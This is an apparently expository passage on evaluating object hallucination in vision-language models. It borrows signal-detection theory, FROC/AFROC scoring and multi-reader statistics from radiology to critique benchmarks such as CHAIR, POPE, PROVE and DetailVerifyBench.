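In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace an object in a photograph with one that rarely appears in such a scene. They made 1,387 altered pictures from 757 originals and asked about the inserted object, another object that was still there, and absent objects that usually accompany the removed one.

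Removing an object from a picture made models less likely to report absent objects that usually appear with it. Accuracy on these absent objects rose by 10.2 points for Kimi-VL, but by less than 2 points for most models. Accuracy on the objects still in the picture fell by 2 to 8 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of familiar context, but the editing may also have damaged those parts of the picture. A control that replaces the original object with an equally likely one would help to distinguish the two explanations.

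Models failed to report the inserted object 6.8–29.3% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this a hallucination rate, but these errors are misses. They also suggest that newer models may rely more on context, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 27.3% of the inserted objects and the older LLaVA-NeXT-8B missed 6.8%. But on the altered pictures, Qwen falsely reported 1.9% of the absent objects, compared with 17.8% for LLaVA-NeXT. Treating the inserted objects as present and the others as absent gives a d′ of 2.68 for Qwen and 2.41 for LLaVA-NeXT, with criteria of +0.74 and −0.28. Qwen missed more objects because its threshold for saying yes was higher. InternVL2.5-8B, which missed 29.3%, was worse at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, with a d′ of about 1.4.

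No criterion can push the score on a balanced test below 50%, because a model scores that low only if it says yes more often about absent things than about present ones. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, asked 18 models whether two photographs showed the same animal. The hard pairs showed either the same animal looking as different as possible or different animals looking as similar as possible. On these pairs, 17 models scored below chance, presumably because they judged by general resemblance rather than by the stripes or spots that identify an individual.

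### Rare targets

Balanced tests are unlike most real searches. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that volunteers searching cluttered displays missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

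Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists in 2013. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

Wolfe and colleagues ran further laboratory experiments in 2007 and attributed the effect to a change in the criterion, with little change in discriminability. Demanding more evidence for something rare reduces the total number of errors, but it is harmful in screening because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary recall. In 2003, David Gur and colleagues had varied the frequency of chest abnormalities between 2% and 28% and found no measurable effect on radiologists' ROC areas. This fits the same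 explanation, since a change of criterion moves a reader along the curve without changing the area under it.

A VLM that answers each question in a separate conversation can't detect that targets have become rare. Its hit and false-alarm rates should stay the same if the pictures are equally difficult, so we can calculate its performance at 5% prevalence from a balanced test, as with models A and B. The same calculation would be wrong for a radiologist, whose hit rate changes with how common targets are.

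A user can tell a model how common the targets are, but the model may not use the information correctly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied language models that judged whether a text was written by a person or an AI. Telling a model that 5% of the texts are by an AI, instead of 50%, should lower its log-odds of answering "AI" by ln 19, or 2.94. Before post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, the models' log-odds moved by less than they should have. After post-training, they moved by more than they should have in most cases. Whether VLMs adjust better when they judge images remains to be tested.

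### High discriminability with extreme criteria

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 VLMs with 1,667 adults. The test had 66 real portraits and two AI-generated versions of each. Models and people judged one portrait at a time after seeing four labelled examples. Here a hit means calling a generated portrait AI, and the accuracies weight real and generated portraits equally.

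| Observer | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their 20s (average) | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |

Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also called 23% of the real ones AI. With a neutral criterion, its d′ of 3.41 would have given it an accuracy of about 96%. Its bias towards answering "AI" lowered its score to that of an average young adult. Other models had stronger biases, with Claude Opus 4.8 calling 87% of all the portraits AI (c = −1.10) and Llama 4 Maverick calling nearly all of them real (c = +1.45).

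Kim and colleagues conclude that models now see better than young adults but lack the human balance between suspicion and trust. The first claim is well supported, although the portraits had been online since August 2025 and could have been in the models' training data. The second claim relies on comparing single models with averages for groups of people. People's accuracy declined with age, but their average criterion stayed near zero in every age group. A group with many suspicious people and many trusting ones could also average near zero. A fair comparison would show how much the criterion varies from person to person.

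The models' explanations revealed little about how readily they answered "AI". They cited over-smooth skin more often than any other cue. When they did, their accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on generated portraits and 78 points lower on real ones, as would be expected if they mostly cited it when answering "AI". The cue was still somewhat informative, since "AI" answers that mentioned it were right 12 points more often than those that didn't. In the survey, 49% of the people said they had relied on feeling or intuition, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned intuition or uncertainty.

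### Why some models lean towards yes

Researchers have often blamed the yes-bias of earlier VLMs on training data with too many questions whose answer was "yes". Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, propose a cause inside the model. The input begins with fixed system tokens, followed by the image and the question. These tokens contain almost no information about the task, yet other studies have found that they often receive more than 70% of the attention.

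The researchers worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. In the last eight of its 32 layers, they moved all the attention on the system tokens to the image and the question. They tested this on six benchmarks of paired questions, which differ slightly in picture or wording so that the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. On three of the benchmarks, the unaltered model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time. The change reduced the share of "yes" answers on all six and improved accuracy on five. On one benchmark, the share of pairs with both answers right more than doubled.

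Removing the attention without moving it elsewhere had little effect. Moving it all to the question worked better than moving it all to the image, so the bias doesn't come simply from too little attention to the image.

These gains don't establish that the model became better at telling yes from no, because a shift in criterion alone can raise scores. A model with a d′ of only 0.5 and a criterion of −2 is 51% accurate and, if its errors are independent, gets both answers right in 4% of pairs. With the same d′ and a criterion of zero, it is 60% accurate and gets 36% of pairs right. Reporting d′ before and after the change would have separated better discrimination from a shift in criterion. The same applies to contrastive decoding and other methods that adjust a model's word probabilities.

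The yes-bias is also no longer typical. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B lean slightly towards "no" on both POPE and ORIC. Label errors in POPE exaggerate the leaning there, because they turn some correct "no" answers into misses.

### Where the two numbers can mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide. This may well be false for objects in photographs, where a dog can fill the frame or be a few brown pixels behind a fence. Suppose the curve for present objects has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the threshold at 0.5, the hit and false-alarm rates are 84% and 31%, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.5. With the threshold at 2, the rates are 50% and 2.3%, and the formula gives 2.0. The model appears to see better at the higher threshold, though only the threshold has changed. This problem can't be detected from a single pair of rates, so small differences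 in d′ between models with very different criteria mean little.

A full ROC curve avoids this assumption, but it needs graded evidence, such as the logits for "yes" and "no" or a confidence rating. In a pilot test by Laubrock, Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 16% of AI-written chat messages AI, which suggests it can barely recognize them. Yet its confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. The ratings contained much of the information needed to recognize AI-written messages, but the model's criterion for calling a message AI was too strict for its answers to reflect this.

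If a model never misses, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions before calculating each rate, as Rayeed et al. and Kim et al. both do. Claude Fable 5's d′ of 3.41 depends on this correction. If the model had missed just one of the 132 generated portraits, its d′ would have been about 3.0, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

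When every model's hit rate is near its ceiling, d′ and c stop being separate measurements. This happened in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models could tell words they had produced from words they had been given. Because z(H) was about 2.75 for every model, d′ was about 5.5 + 2c. A model could get a high d′ just by rarely claiming a word as its own.

A criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model. Kim and colleagues repeated their test with five other sets of example portraits. Over the six runs, the models changed their answer at least once on 26% of the portraits, though some of this was random variation between runs. On the five new sets, GPT-5.5's accuracy ranged from 72% to 89%, and Claude Fable 5's averaged 92%. The run that gave Claude Fable 5 a criterion of −0.97 was therefore unusually poor, and the model's typical leaning may be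 milder.

Averaging over prompts can hide such shifts. If one prompt makes a model behave like model A and another makes it behave like model B, its average hit and false-alarm rates are 80% and 20%. Those averages give a d′ of 1.68 instead of 1.81 and a neutral criterion, even though the model's criterion wasn't neutral under either prompt. The values for GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE and ORIC come from averages over four wordings, so their true discriminability may be slightly higher.

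## Scoring free descriptions: claims, locations and omissions

Each answer to a yes-or-no question is a single decision, and d′ and the ROC curve measure how well a model makes such decisions. When a user asks for a description of a kitchen, the model chooses what to mention and may make thirty claims in one answer. Some of those claims may be true and others false, so a single verdict on the whole description would not show which ones are false. Scoring a description therefore requires checking each claim and counting what was left out.

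### Counting false mentions

CHAIR, the metric that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for captions, has two formulas:

CHAIRᵢ = mentioned objects that are not in the image / all mentioned objects

CHAIRₛ = sentences that mention at least one such object / all sentences

The caption about a woman with a phone on a bench mentions three objects. The bench wasn't there, so the caption's CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and its CHAIRₛ is 1. Another program's caption left out the bench and scored 0 on both. But the false caption scored higher on CIDEr, a standard score that compares a caption with ones people wrote, by 0.87 to 0.54. Training a captioning program to maximize CIDEr could also make it hallucinate more. In one case, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 on the test set while the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

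To calculate CHAIR, a program converts each word of the caption to the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 object categories. "Player" counts as a person, and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it in the image or if one of the human-written captions mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because either one alone made the hallucination rate too high. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave many objects out.

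Because the vocabulary is fixed, a made-up tree, window or text on a sign doesn't affect a caption's score. Neither do wrong colours, numbers or positions.

The second formula also means something different now than it did in 2018, when captions were one sentence long. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and counts the share of whole captions with at least one invented object. Longer captions mention more objects, so they score far worse even when the model is equally reliable on each one. If each mention has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error and one with twenty has a 64% chance.

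Because neither formula counts omissions, a model that describes every photograph as "a picture" can't get anything wrong.

### How radiologists score marks

A chest X-ray can contain no nodules or several, so radiologists had to solve the same problem. In an ROC study, readers give each image one rating, so a reader who mistakes a harmless blood vessel in the left lung for a tumour and misses the real tumour in the right still gets credit. Studies therefore often score locations too. For example, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports how many cancer cases readers called suspicious and, separately, how many cancers they marked in the right place.

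In a free-response study, readers mark every place they find suspicious and rate their confidence in each mark, so an image can have any number of mark-rating pairs, including none. In *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data*, Schultheiss, Schmette and colleagues (2021) gave nine radiologists 20 seconds for each of 201 images. The radiologists marked nodules and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. A mark within 30 pixels of a nodule's centre counted as a hit.

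Two fractions summarize the marks whose rating is at least some threshold ζ:

Lesion localization fraction (LLF) = lesions correctly marked / all lesions

Non-lesion localization fraction (NLF) = false marks / all images

Lowering ζ includes more marks, so LLF and NLF both rise or stay the same. The FROC curve plots LLF against NLF as ζ varies. LLF can't exceed 1, but NLF has no upper limit, because a reader can make any number of false marks on an image. The area under the curve therefore has no fixed maximum, which makes it a poor summary.

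The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve replaces NLF with the share of images that have at least one false mark rated ζ or higher. Only the highest-rated false mark on each image matters, so this axis also ends at 1 and the area under the curve lies between 0 and 1. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, a study of brain scans, uses the AFROC for this reason. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen lesion has a higher rating than the highest-rated false mark on a randomly chosen image. An unmarked lesion or image gets the lowest possible rating and a tie counts as half, so a reader who marks nothing scores 0.5.

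A patient with six lesions still affects LLF six times as much as a patient with one. The weighted AFROC addresses this by weighting the lesions so that the weights within each image add up to 1. In Schultheiss and colleagues' study, each nodule in an image with three had a weight of 1/3.

The table shows results for four of their radiologists and for RetinaNet, the better of two neural networks they tested. The first three columns of results are calculated from their counts of true and false marks among 370 nodules.

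| Reader | LLF | NLF | False share of marks | Weighted AFROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.82 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 5% | 0.74 |
| Radiologist 6 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 11% | 0.87 |
| Radiologist 8 | 0.76 | 1.37 | 50% | 0.54 |
| RetinaNet | 0.72 | 0.33 | 20% | 0.81 |

The false share of marks is CHAIRᵢ applied to nodules. Radiologist 4 did better than radiologist 6 by that measure, despite missing half the nodules. The weighted AFROC reverses their order because radiologist 6 found 109 more nodules and made 26 more false marks. It also ranks radiologist 8 last by a wide margin for making 276 false marks. The areas under the AFROC curves are less exact than they look, since Schultheiss and colleagues took the false-mark axis from only the 20 images without nodules.

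### The same curve for captions

Suppose a model describes four images that contain ten objects in total and rates its confidence in each claim. Its captions make five true claims and one false one with a high confidence threshold, and eight true claims and three false ones with a low threshold.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true objects reported (LLF) | 5/10 = 0.5 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
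| False claims per image (NLF) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| False share of mentions (CHAIRᵢ) | 1/6 = 0.17 | 3/11 = 0.27 |

CHAIR alone gives the high threshold a better score, so it rewards the model for making fewer claims. The two fractions show that the low threshold adds three true claims and two false ones. This may be an improvement for someone searching a photo collection, but may not be for someone who can't see the picture.

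Weighting matters here too. If one of the four images is a street scene with seven of the ten objects and the others have one object each, a model that reported everything in the street scene but only one of the other three objects would have an LLF of 0.8. Its weighted LLF would be 0.5, because it missed the only object in two of the four images.

To use this method on captions, researchers need a confidence rating and a location for each claim, as well as a complete reference standard. The confidence ratings are the easiest to obtain. They don't have to be calibrated, because the curve depends only on their order. The probability of the word "fork" is a rough substitute for the model's confidence that a fork is present, but it also depends on how likely the model is to generate "cutlery" instead. Researchers can also ask the model to rate its claims, or generate many captions and count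 how many mention each object. An ordinary caption contains only claims that pass the model's usual threshold, so the curve stops there unless researchers also prompt the model for low-confidence claims.

Without locations, a claim can be scored as correct by accident. If a model reports a cup on a table where there is none, but there is a cup on a shelf behind it, CHAIR counts the claim as true. Many current VLMs can output a box around an object on request, and a scoring program could compare this box with an outline of the object, much as Schultheiss and colleagues compared marks with nodules.

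The reference standard is the hardest part. Schultheiss and colleagues got a nearly complete one by adding nodules by computer to CT scans that had none, then calculating the X-ray image that each scan would produce. This made the data less realistic, since all 370 nodules came from 19 originals. Only one radiologist, with three years' experience, had checked that the original scans were free of nodules.

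A complete reference standard takes much more work to build for real findings. In *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, Thorén, Johnsson and colleagues (2021) looked at findings outside the bowel on CT scans of 49 patients. Using the original reports, their own rereading, additional scans with a contrast agent, and four years of medical records, they compiled a reference standard of 48 findings that might need follow-up. Five experienced radiologists read the scans taken without contrast at two radiation doses, and 14 of the 48 findings were not marked by any of them at either dose. A reference standard built only from what these readers marked would have left out those 14. However, some of the findings may have been invisible without the contrast agent, and failing to report those would not count as an omission.

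Photographs are also like these patients in that nearly all contain something to report, so there are hardly any "normal" images from which to calculate the false-mark axis of an AFROC. Thorén and colleagues had the same problem when measuring detection, and used the false marks on all patients instead.

### When a mention is not a claim

Before anyone can score a claim, they have to decide whether the text makes one. A caption that describes "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't say that there are people in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, distinguish four kinds of mention that don't assert an object's presence:

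- purpose, as with the people who might use the bench
- depiction, such as a ship in a painting
- negation, such as "no cars are visible"
- hedging, such as "possibly a remote control"

Hsu and colleagues collected 25,497 object mentions from five VLMs' captions of COCO images. GPT-4o classified the mentions, and two people who checked 250 of them agreed with 91% of its labels on average. CHAIR counted 46–54% of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. It left out the rest, either because the object was in the picture or because CHAIR's word list or reference captions differed from those of Hsu and colleagues.

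This hardly mattered for older models. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated 28.2% of the objects it asserted, and only about 2% of the mentions that CHAIR counted as hallucinations were non-assertive. In the four newer models, the hallucination rate was 5.7–8.9%, and non-assertive mentions made up 28–37% of those CHAIR counted. Of 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR wrongly counts 25 of these as hallucinations. The other 950 include 63 real hallucinations, of which CHAIR detects 43. So 25 of the 68 mentions that CHAIR counts, or 37%, are not false claims. As with POPE's label errors, scoring mistakes make up a growing share of the errors counted as models improve.

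Some of the 20 hallucinations that CHAIR seems to miss may be real objects, because Hsu and colleagues counted an object as present only if annotators had outlined it, a rule Rohrbach and colleagues had found too strict. This doesn't affect the 37% figure.

Using a language model as the judge helps only partly. THRONE, a newer metric that asks a language model whether a caption implies that an object exists, handles most negations correctly. But it counts 58–66% of depictions as hallucinations, and for every model this share is higher than CHAIR's. A method that claims to reduce hallucination could improve its score on either metric by discouraging cautious wording.

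Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that whether to count "possibly a remote control" as a claim is a matter of convention. Scorers can avoid this choice by rating how certain each claim is. Thorén and colleagues' radiologists rated each mark as a possible, probable or certain finding, and a hedged mention could likewise enter a FROC curve as a claim with a low rating. If the object were absent, the hedged mention would count as a false claim only at low thresholds, while a confident invention would count at every threshold.

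### Helpful and truthful answers

Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, score both what an answer includes and what it gets wrong. Their benchmark, PROVE, has 10,600 open-ended questions about 5,000 photographs. People had written a detailed description of each photograph, averaging 136 words. A language model converted each description into a scene graph, a list of about 41 facts such as "the wall is grey" or "the birdhouse is on the tree". Another language model wrote the questions, each with a short program to check its answer against the graph, and the researchers discarded every question that failed the check.

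To score a response, a language model splits it into facts of the same form. Helpfulness is recall, the share of the reference answer's facts that the response contains, excluding facts the question already revealed, so it corresponds to LLF. Truthfulness is precision, the share of the response's facts that match the scene graph or, according to a separate detection model, the image itself. 1 minus truthfulness therefore corresponds to CHAIRᵢ with a far larger vocabulary.

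| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 85.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 54.6 | 82.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 45.7 | 82.8 |

Prabhu and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier. LLaVA-1.5, a small and old model, was the most truthful, and GPT-4o was the most helpful. On requests to describe something, GPT-4o was 7.9 points more helpful than LLaVA-1.5 and 2.6 points less truthful. On narrower questions, it was 7.1 points more helpful and only 1.0 point less truthful. This may be because longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes.

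Prabhu and colleagues conclude that models trade truthfulness for helpfulness, but the evidence across models is weak. A trade-off should produce a negative correlation between the two scores, and they found a slightly positive one of 0.1. Leaving out Qwen2-VL-2B, which scored poorly on both, changes the correlation to about −0.25, but with eleven models this could easily be chance. The result does support their more modest claim that gains in helpfulness have not brought gains in truthfulness.

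The truthfulness score is also rough. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.57, compared with 0.81 for the helpfulness score. It overestimated truthfulness by 11% on average, while the gap between the best and worst models was only 5 points. When a pocket watch showed 8:30, GPT-4o's answer of approximately 10:10 still scored 75.3 for truthfulness.

A better test of the trade-off would vary the threshold within one model, as in the four-image example. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 may have the same ability but different thresholds for mentioning something, or GPT-4o may perform better at every threshold. One pair of scores per model can't distinguish these possibilities, but a FROC curve for each could.

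### Several images at once

When a model describes a set of images, such as the slices of a CT scan or the photographs in a holiday album, a claim's location includes which image it refers to. Min, Kim and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (MIOH), tested 29 models on 3,484 questions about sets of images. The questions cover the presence, number, appearance and position of objects. All are multiple-choice, so the results apply only indirectly to free descriptions.

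Average accuracy was 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.1%, though Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. On questions about whether an object was present, average accuracy fell from 62.4% on easy sets to 30.0% on sets of eight images, not far above the 20–25% expected from guessing among four or five options. GPT-5 also fell, from 91.4% to 55.3%.

Some decline is expected because errors accumulate across images. A model with a 5% false-alarm rate per image has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in eight images. To test whether accumulation explained the whole decline, Min and colleagues compared two ways of asking whether any image in a set contained an object. The model either saw all the images together or answered a separate question about each one, and the researchers combined the separate answers. Errors also accumulate when the questions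 are separate, yet this method was more accurate for every model they compared. Seeing the images together must therefore cause additional errors.

Questions that asked the model to pick out the right image were the hardest type, with an average accuracy of 34.2%. Accuracy was 26.7% when the model had to find the image containing an object of a particular colour or material. Min and colleagues infer that models often recognize that such an object is somewhere in the set without knowing which image it is in. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because the question types differ in their number of options and therefore in the chance of a lucky guess. But if the inference is right, a description of several images could name the right objects and assign them to the wrong images, and CHAIR applied to the whole set would not detect the error.

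### Finding the words that are wrong

A reader who knows that a long description contains an error still has to find it. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can locate such errors. Gemini 3 Pro wrote captions averaging about 200 words for 1,000 images (screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters). Annotators corrected the errors while changing as little else as possible, so the differences between the two versions show which words were wrong. The annotators found errors in 26% of the nature captions and 90% of the poster captions.

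Other models, and Gemini itself, then had to copy each caption and put tags around the false words. The scores are precision (the share of tagged words that were false), recall (the share of false words that the model tagged) and F1. In a second version of the test, Gemini 3 Flash inserted errors into the corrected captions, and the researchers removed any that GPT-5.2 could spot without the image.

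| Model | F1 on real errors | F1 on inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The scores on real errors probably make the models look worse than they are. Qwen3.5-397B's overall recall was 0.16, but its recall was higher than that for seven of the eight types of error. This could happen if captions with no errors, more than a third of the total, entered the average as zeros. The gap between real and inserted errors is still large within a single type of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 37% of the real errors in reading text and 87% of the inserted ones. For errors about position, it found 13% of the real ones and 62% of the inserted ones. A test with inserted errors therefore greatly overstates how well a model will find real ones, although it ranks the models in much the same order.

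*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on the same problem, in which 27 teams submitted more than 600 sets of predictions. The data came from SHEEP, a collection of 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian to questions about images. VLMs wrote most of the answers, and people wrote 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. Three annotators highlighted the false parts of each answer and labelled them as inventions, mischaracterizations, misread text, miscounts or other errors.

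Systems had to estimate the probability that each character in an answer was part of an error. The best systems averaged a correlation of 0.58 with the annotators' judgments, or 0.46 when they also had to name the type of error. Their overlap score averaged 0.51. This score is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators highlighted, divided by the number that either highlighted.

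People don't agree perfectly on where an error begins and ends either. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SHEEP, gives the example of a false answer about a grazing black sheep. All three annotators called it an invention, but one highlighted the entire answer and another only four phrases, an overlap of 0.54. This is a single example, but it suggests a system could score well below 1 and still be useful.

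The overlap score also favors systems that mark nothing, because it is 1 when an answer has no highlighted errors and the system marks none. Between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test answers had no errors, depending on the language, but the systems marked nothing in 30.7–46.0% of cases. Vázquez and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether a system was right to mark nothing.

Neither benchmark measures omissions, which leave no words to highlight. Mickus and colleagues state that they assess whether an answer is correct, not whether it covers everything in the image.

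### Readers, cases and leaderboard gaps

The order of systems on a leaderboard can change with the sample of test items. Vázquez and colleagues drew 25,000 random samples from their test set and ranked the teams again on each. The team that won at naming error types in English had an average rank of 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1st to 10th place. That interval reflects only the choice of test items. Rewording the prompt or running the same system again could also have changed the order.

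Radiologists use multi-reader multi-case analysis to deal with several sources of chance at once. Several readers interpret the same cases under two conditions, such as two types of scan. *Low tube voltage CT for improved detection of pancreatic cancer*, for example, calculates an area under the curve for each reader with each type of scan and then splits the variation among these areas into its sources. The uncertainty in the average difference between two conditions, with J readers and K cases, is:

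variance = 2 × (A/J + B/K + E/(J × K))

A is how much the effect of the condition varies from reader to reader, B is how much it varies from case to case, and E is everything else. Overall differences in reader skill and case difficulty cancel out because the same readers see the same cases under both conditions. Adding cases reduces the second and third terms but leaves A/J unchanged, so a study with three readers gives little evidence about radiologists in general, however many scans they read.

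Thorén and colleagues treated their five readers and 49 patients as random samples in this way. The average AFROC area was 0.67 (95% interval 0.60–0.74) with the standard radiation dose and 0.62 (0.57–0.67) with a quarter of it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) even though the intervals overlapped. Comparing the separate intervals would have missed it, because each interval includes variation between readers and patients that cancels out in the difference.

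Whether a model outperforms radiologists can also depend on which radiologists are tested. In Schultheiss and colleagues' study, RetinaNet's area of 0.81 was higher than those of four of the nine radiologists and lower than those of the other five. The radiologists' average was 0.78, and the difference between that and RetinaNet's area could easily be chance (p = 0.49). The network would have come out far ahead in a study with only radiologist 8, but behind in one with only radiologist 6.

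To compare two VLMs, we can treat the models as the conditions, the images as the cases, and runs with different prompts as the readers. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a common CHAIR test that uses 500 randomly chosen COCO images. Suppose model A invents an object in 20% of its captions and model B in 16%, and that both do so on the same 10% of images. If only the images vary, the 95% interval for the 4-point gap is 0.5 to 7.5 points, and B seems to be better. If each model's rate also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, testing each model with one prompt widens the interval to −1.4 to 9.4, and the gap could be due to chance. Using 2,000 images only narrows it to about −0.5 to 8.5, while using ten prompts on the original 500 images gives roughly 0.3 to 7.7. A standard deviation of 1.5 points is modest compared with how much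 GPT-5.5's accuracy at recognizing AI-generated portraits changed with the example pictures.

Different papers may also draw different sets of 500 images. Image difficulty then no longer cancels out, and the interval for the same gap with one prompt per model is about −2.3 to 10.3 points.

The images must also be the unit of sampling, even when a benchmark has many questions about each. A blurred photograph can make all six of POPE's questions about it harder, so treating them as six independent cases would make the intervals too narrow. Schultheiss and colleagues' study has a similar weakness, because its 201 X-rays came from only 21 CT scans.

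When the claim is that a method reduces hallucination in VLMs generally, the models take the place of the readers. If a method lowers the error rate by 5 points in one model, 4 in another and 0 in a third, the average gain is 3 points. Treating the three models as a random sample gives a 95% interval of −3.6 to 9.6, so the method might not help the next model. This interval is probably too narrow, because the models in a typical test are not a random sample. Several may come from the same family or have been trained on the same data, so they provide less evidence about other models than the same number of unrelated ones would.

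## Stating uncertainty and declining to answer

An answer like "possibly a remote control" shows that a model is unsure but doesn't explain why. Suppose someone photographs a kitchen clock and asks a model what time it shows. If the upload failed and the model received a black rectangle, it should report that it has no usable picture, so the user can send it again. If a vase hides the hour hand, the picture is usable but doesn't show enough to determine the time, and the user needs a photo from another angle. If the clock is in plain view but the model reads clocks badly, as GPT-4o did when it misread 8:30 as about 10:10, it should give its best reading with a warning, and the user should check with someone who can read a clock. If the model only answers "I'm not sure what time it is", the user can't tell which of these steps to take.

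The line between a picture that doesn't settle a question and a model that reads the picture badly depends partly on the reader. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, sorted 926 unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs by what was missing, sometimes giving more than one reason. In 52% the relevant thing was too small or blurred, in 44% something hid it, and in 11% the picture's edge cut it off. Text was illegible in 11%, the thing was absent in 10%, and only 2% needed outside knowledge. A vase in front of a clock hides the hour hand from everyone, but a distant street sign may be too small for one reader and not for another. A model that turns a photograph into 70 tokens will find more things too small than one that uses 1,120.

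*Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the older division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of information or understanding, so more information or a better model could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the situation, such as whether a child on a swing is about to fall. This division is less useful for reports on images, because "epistemic" covers both a clock whose hour hand is hidden and a model that can't read clocks. The paper also counts ambiguous questions as aleatoric, though asking "Which man do you mean?" would often resolve them.

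### How radiologists put doubt into words

Breast radiologists attach numbers and actions to their doubts. The American College of Radiology publishes a system called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), in which each mammogram report ends with a category. In the 2013 edition, the categories for findings that might be cancer are:

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
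|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Another scan in about six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Over 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Over 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Over 50%, under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images, or earlier ones for comparison, before deciding. The system therefore separates "I can't tell from these images" from "I have looked, and the chance of cancer is about 5%", whereas a vague hedge could mean either.

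Each category implies a cancer rate that researchers can check. In 1991, shortly before the first edition, Edward Sickles followed up 3,184 findings that radiologists had judged probably benign. Of these, 17 were cancer, or 0.5%, which is below the 2% limit.

Most other radiology reports express doubt in whatever words the radiologist chooses. In 2003, Ramin Khorasani and colleagues asked radiologists and other doctors to rank common phrases by how much certainty they conveyed, and found poor agreement. In 2016, David Panicek and Hedvig Hricak proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "consistent with" means more than 90% certain, "suspicious for" or "probable" about 75%, "possible" about 50%, "less likely" about 25%, and "unlikely" less than 10%.

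A shared vocabulary makes a writer's meaning clear, but the writer can still be wrong. A referring doctor may understand what a radiologist means by "consistent with" and still be misled if only 70% of those diagnoses turn out correct. The same applies to a VLM that learns the vocabulary, so its stated confidence needs checking against results.

### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions about photographs and gets six right. It is 90% sure of five answers, four of which are right, and 60% sure of the other five, two of which are right.

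Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The usual version groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, suppose half the answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while the other half have an average confidence of 0.6 and 40% are correct. The calibration error is then 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15.

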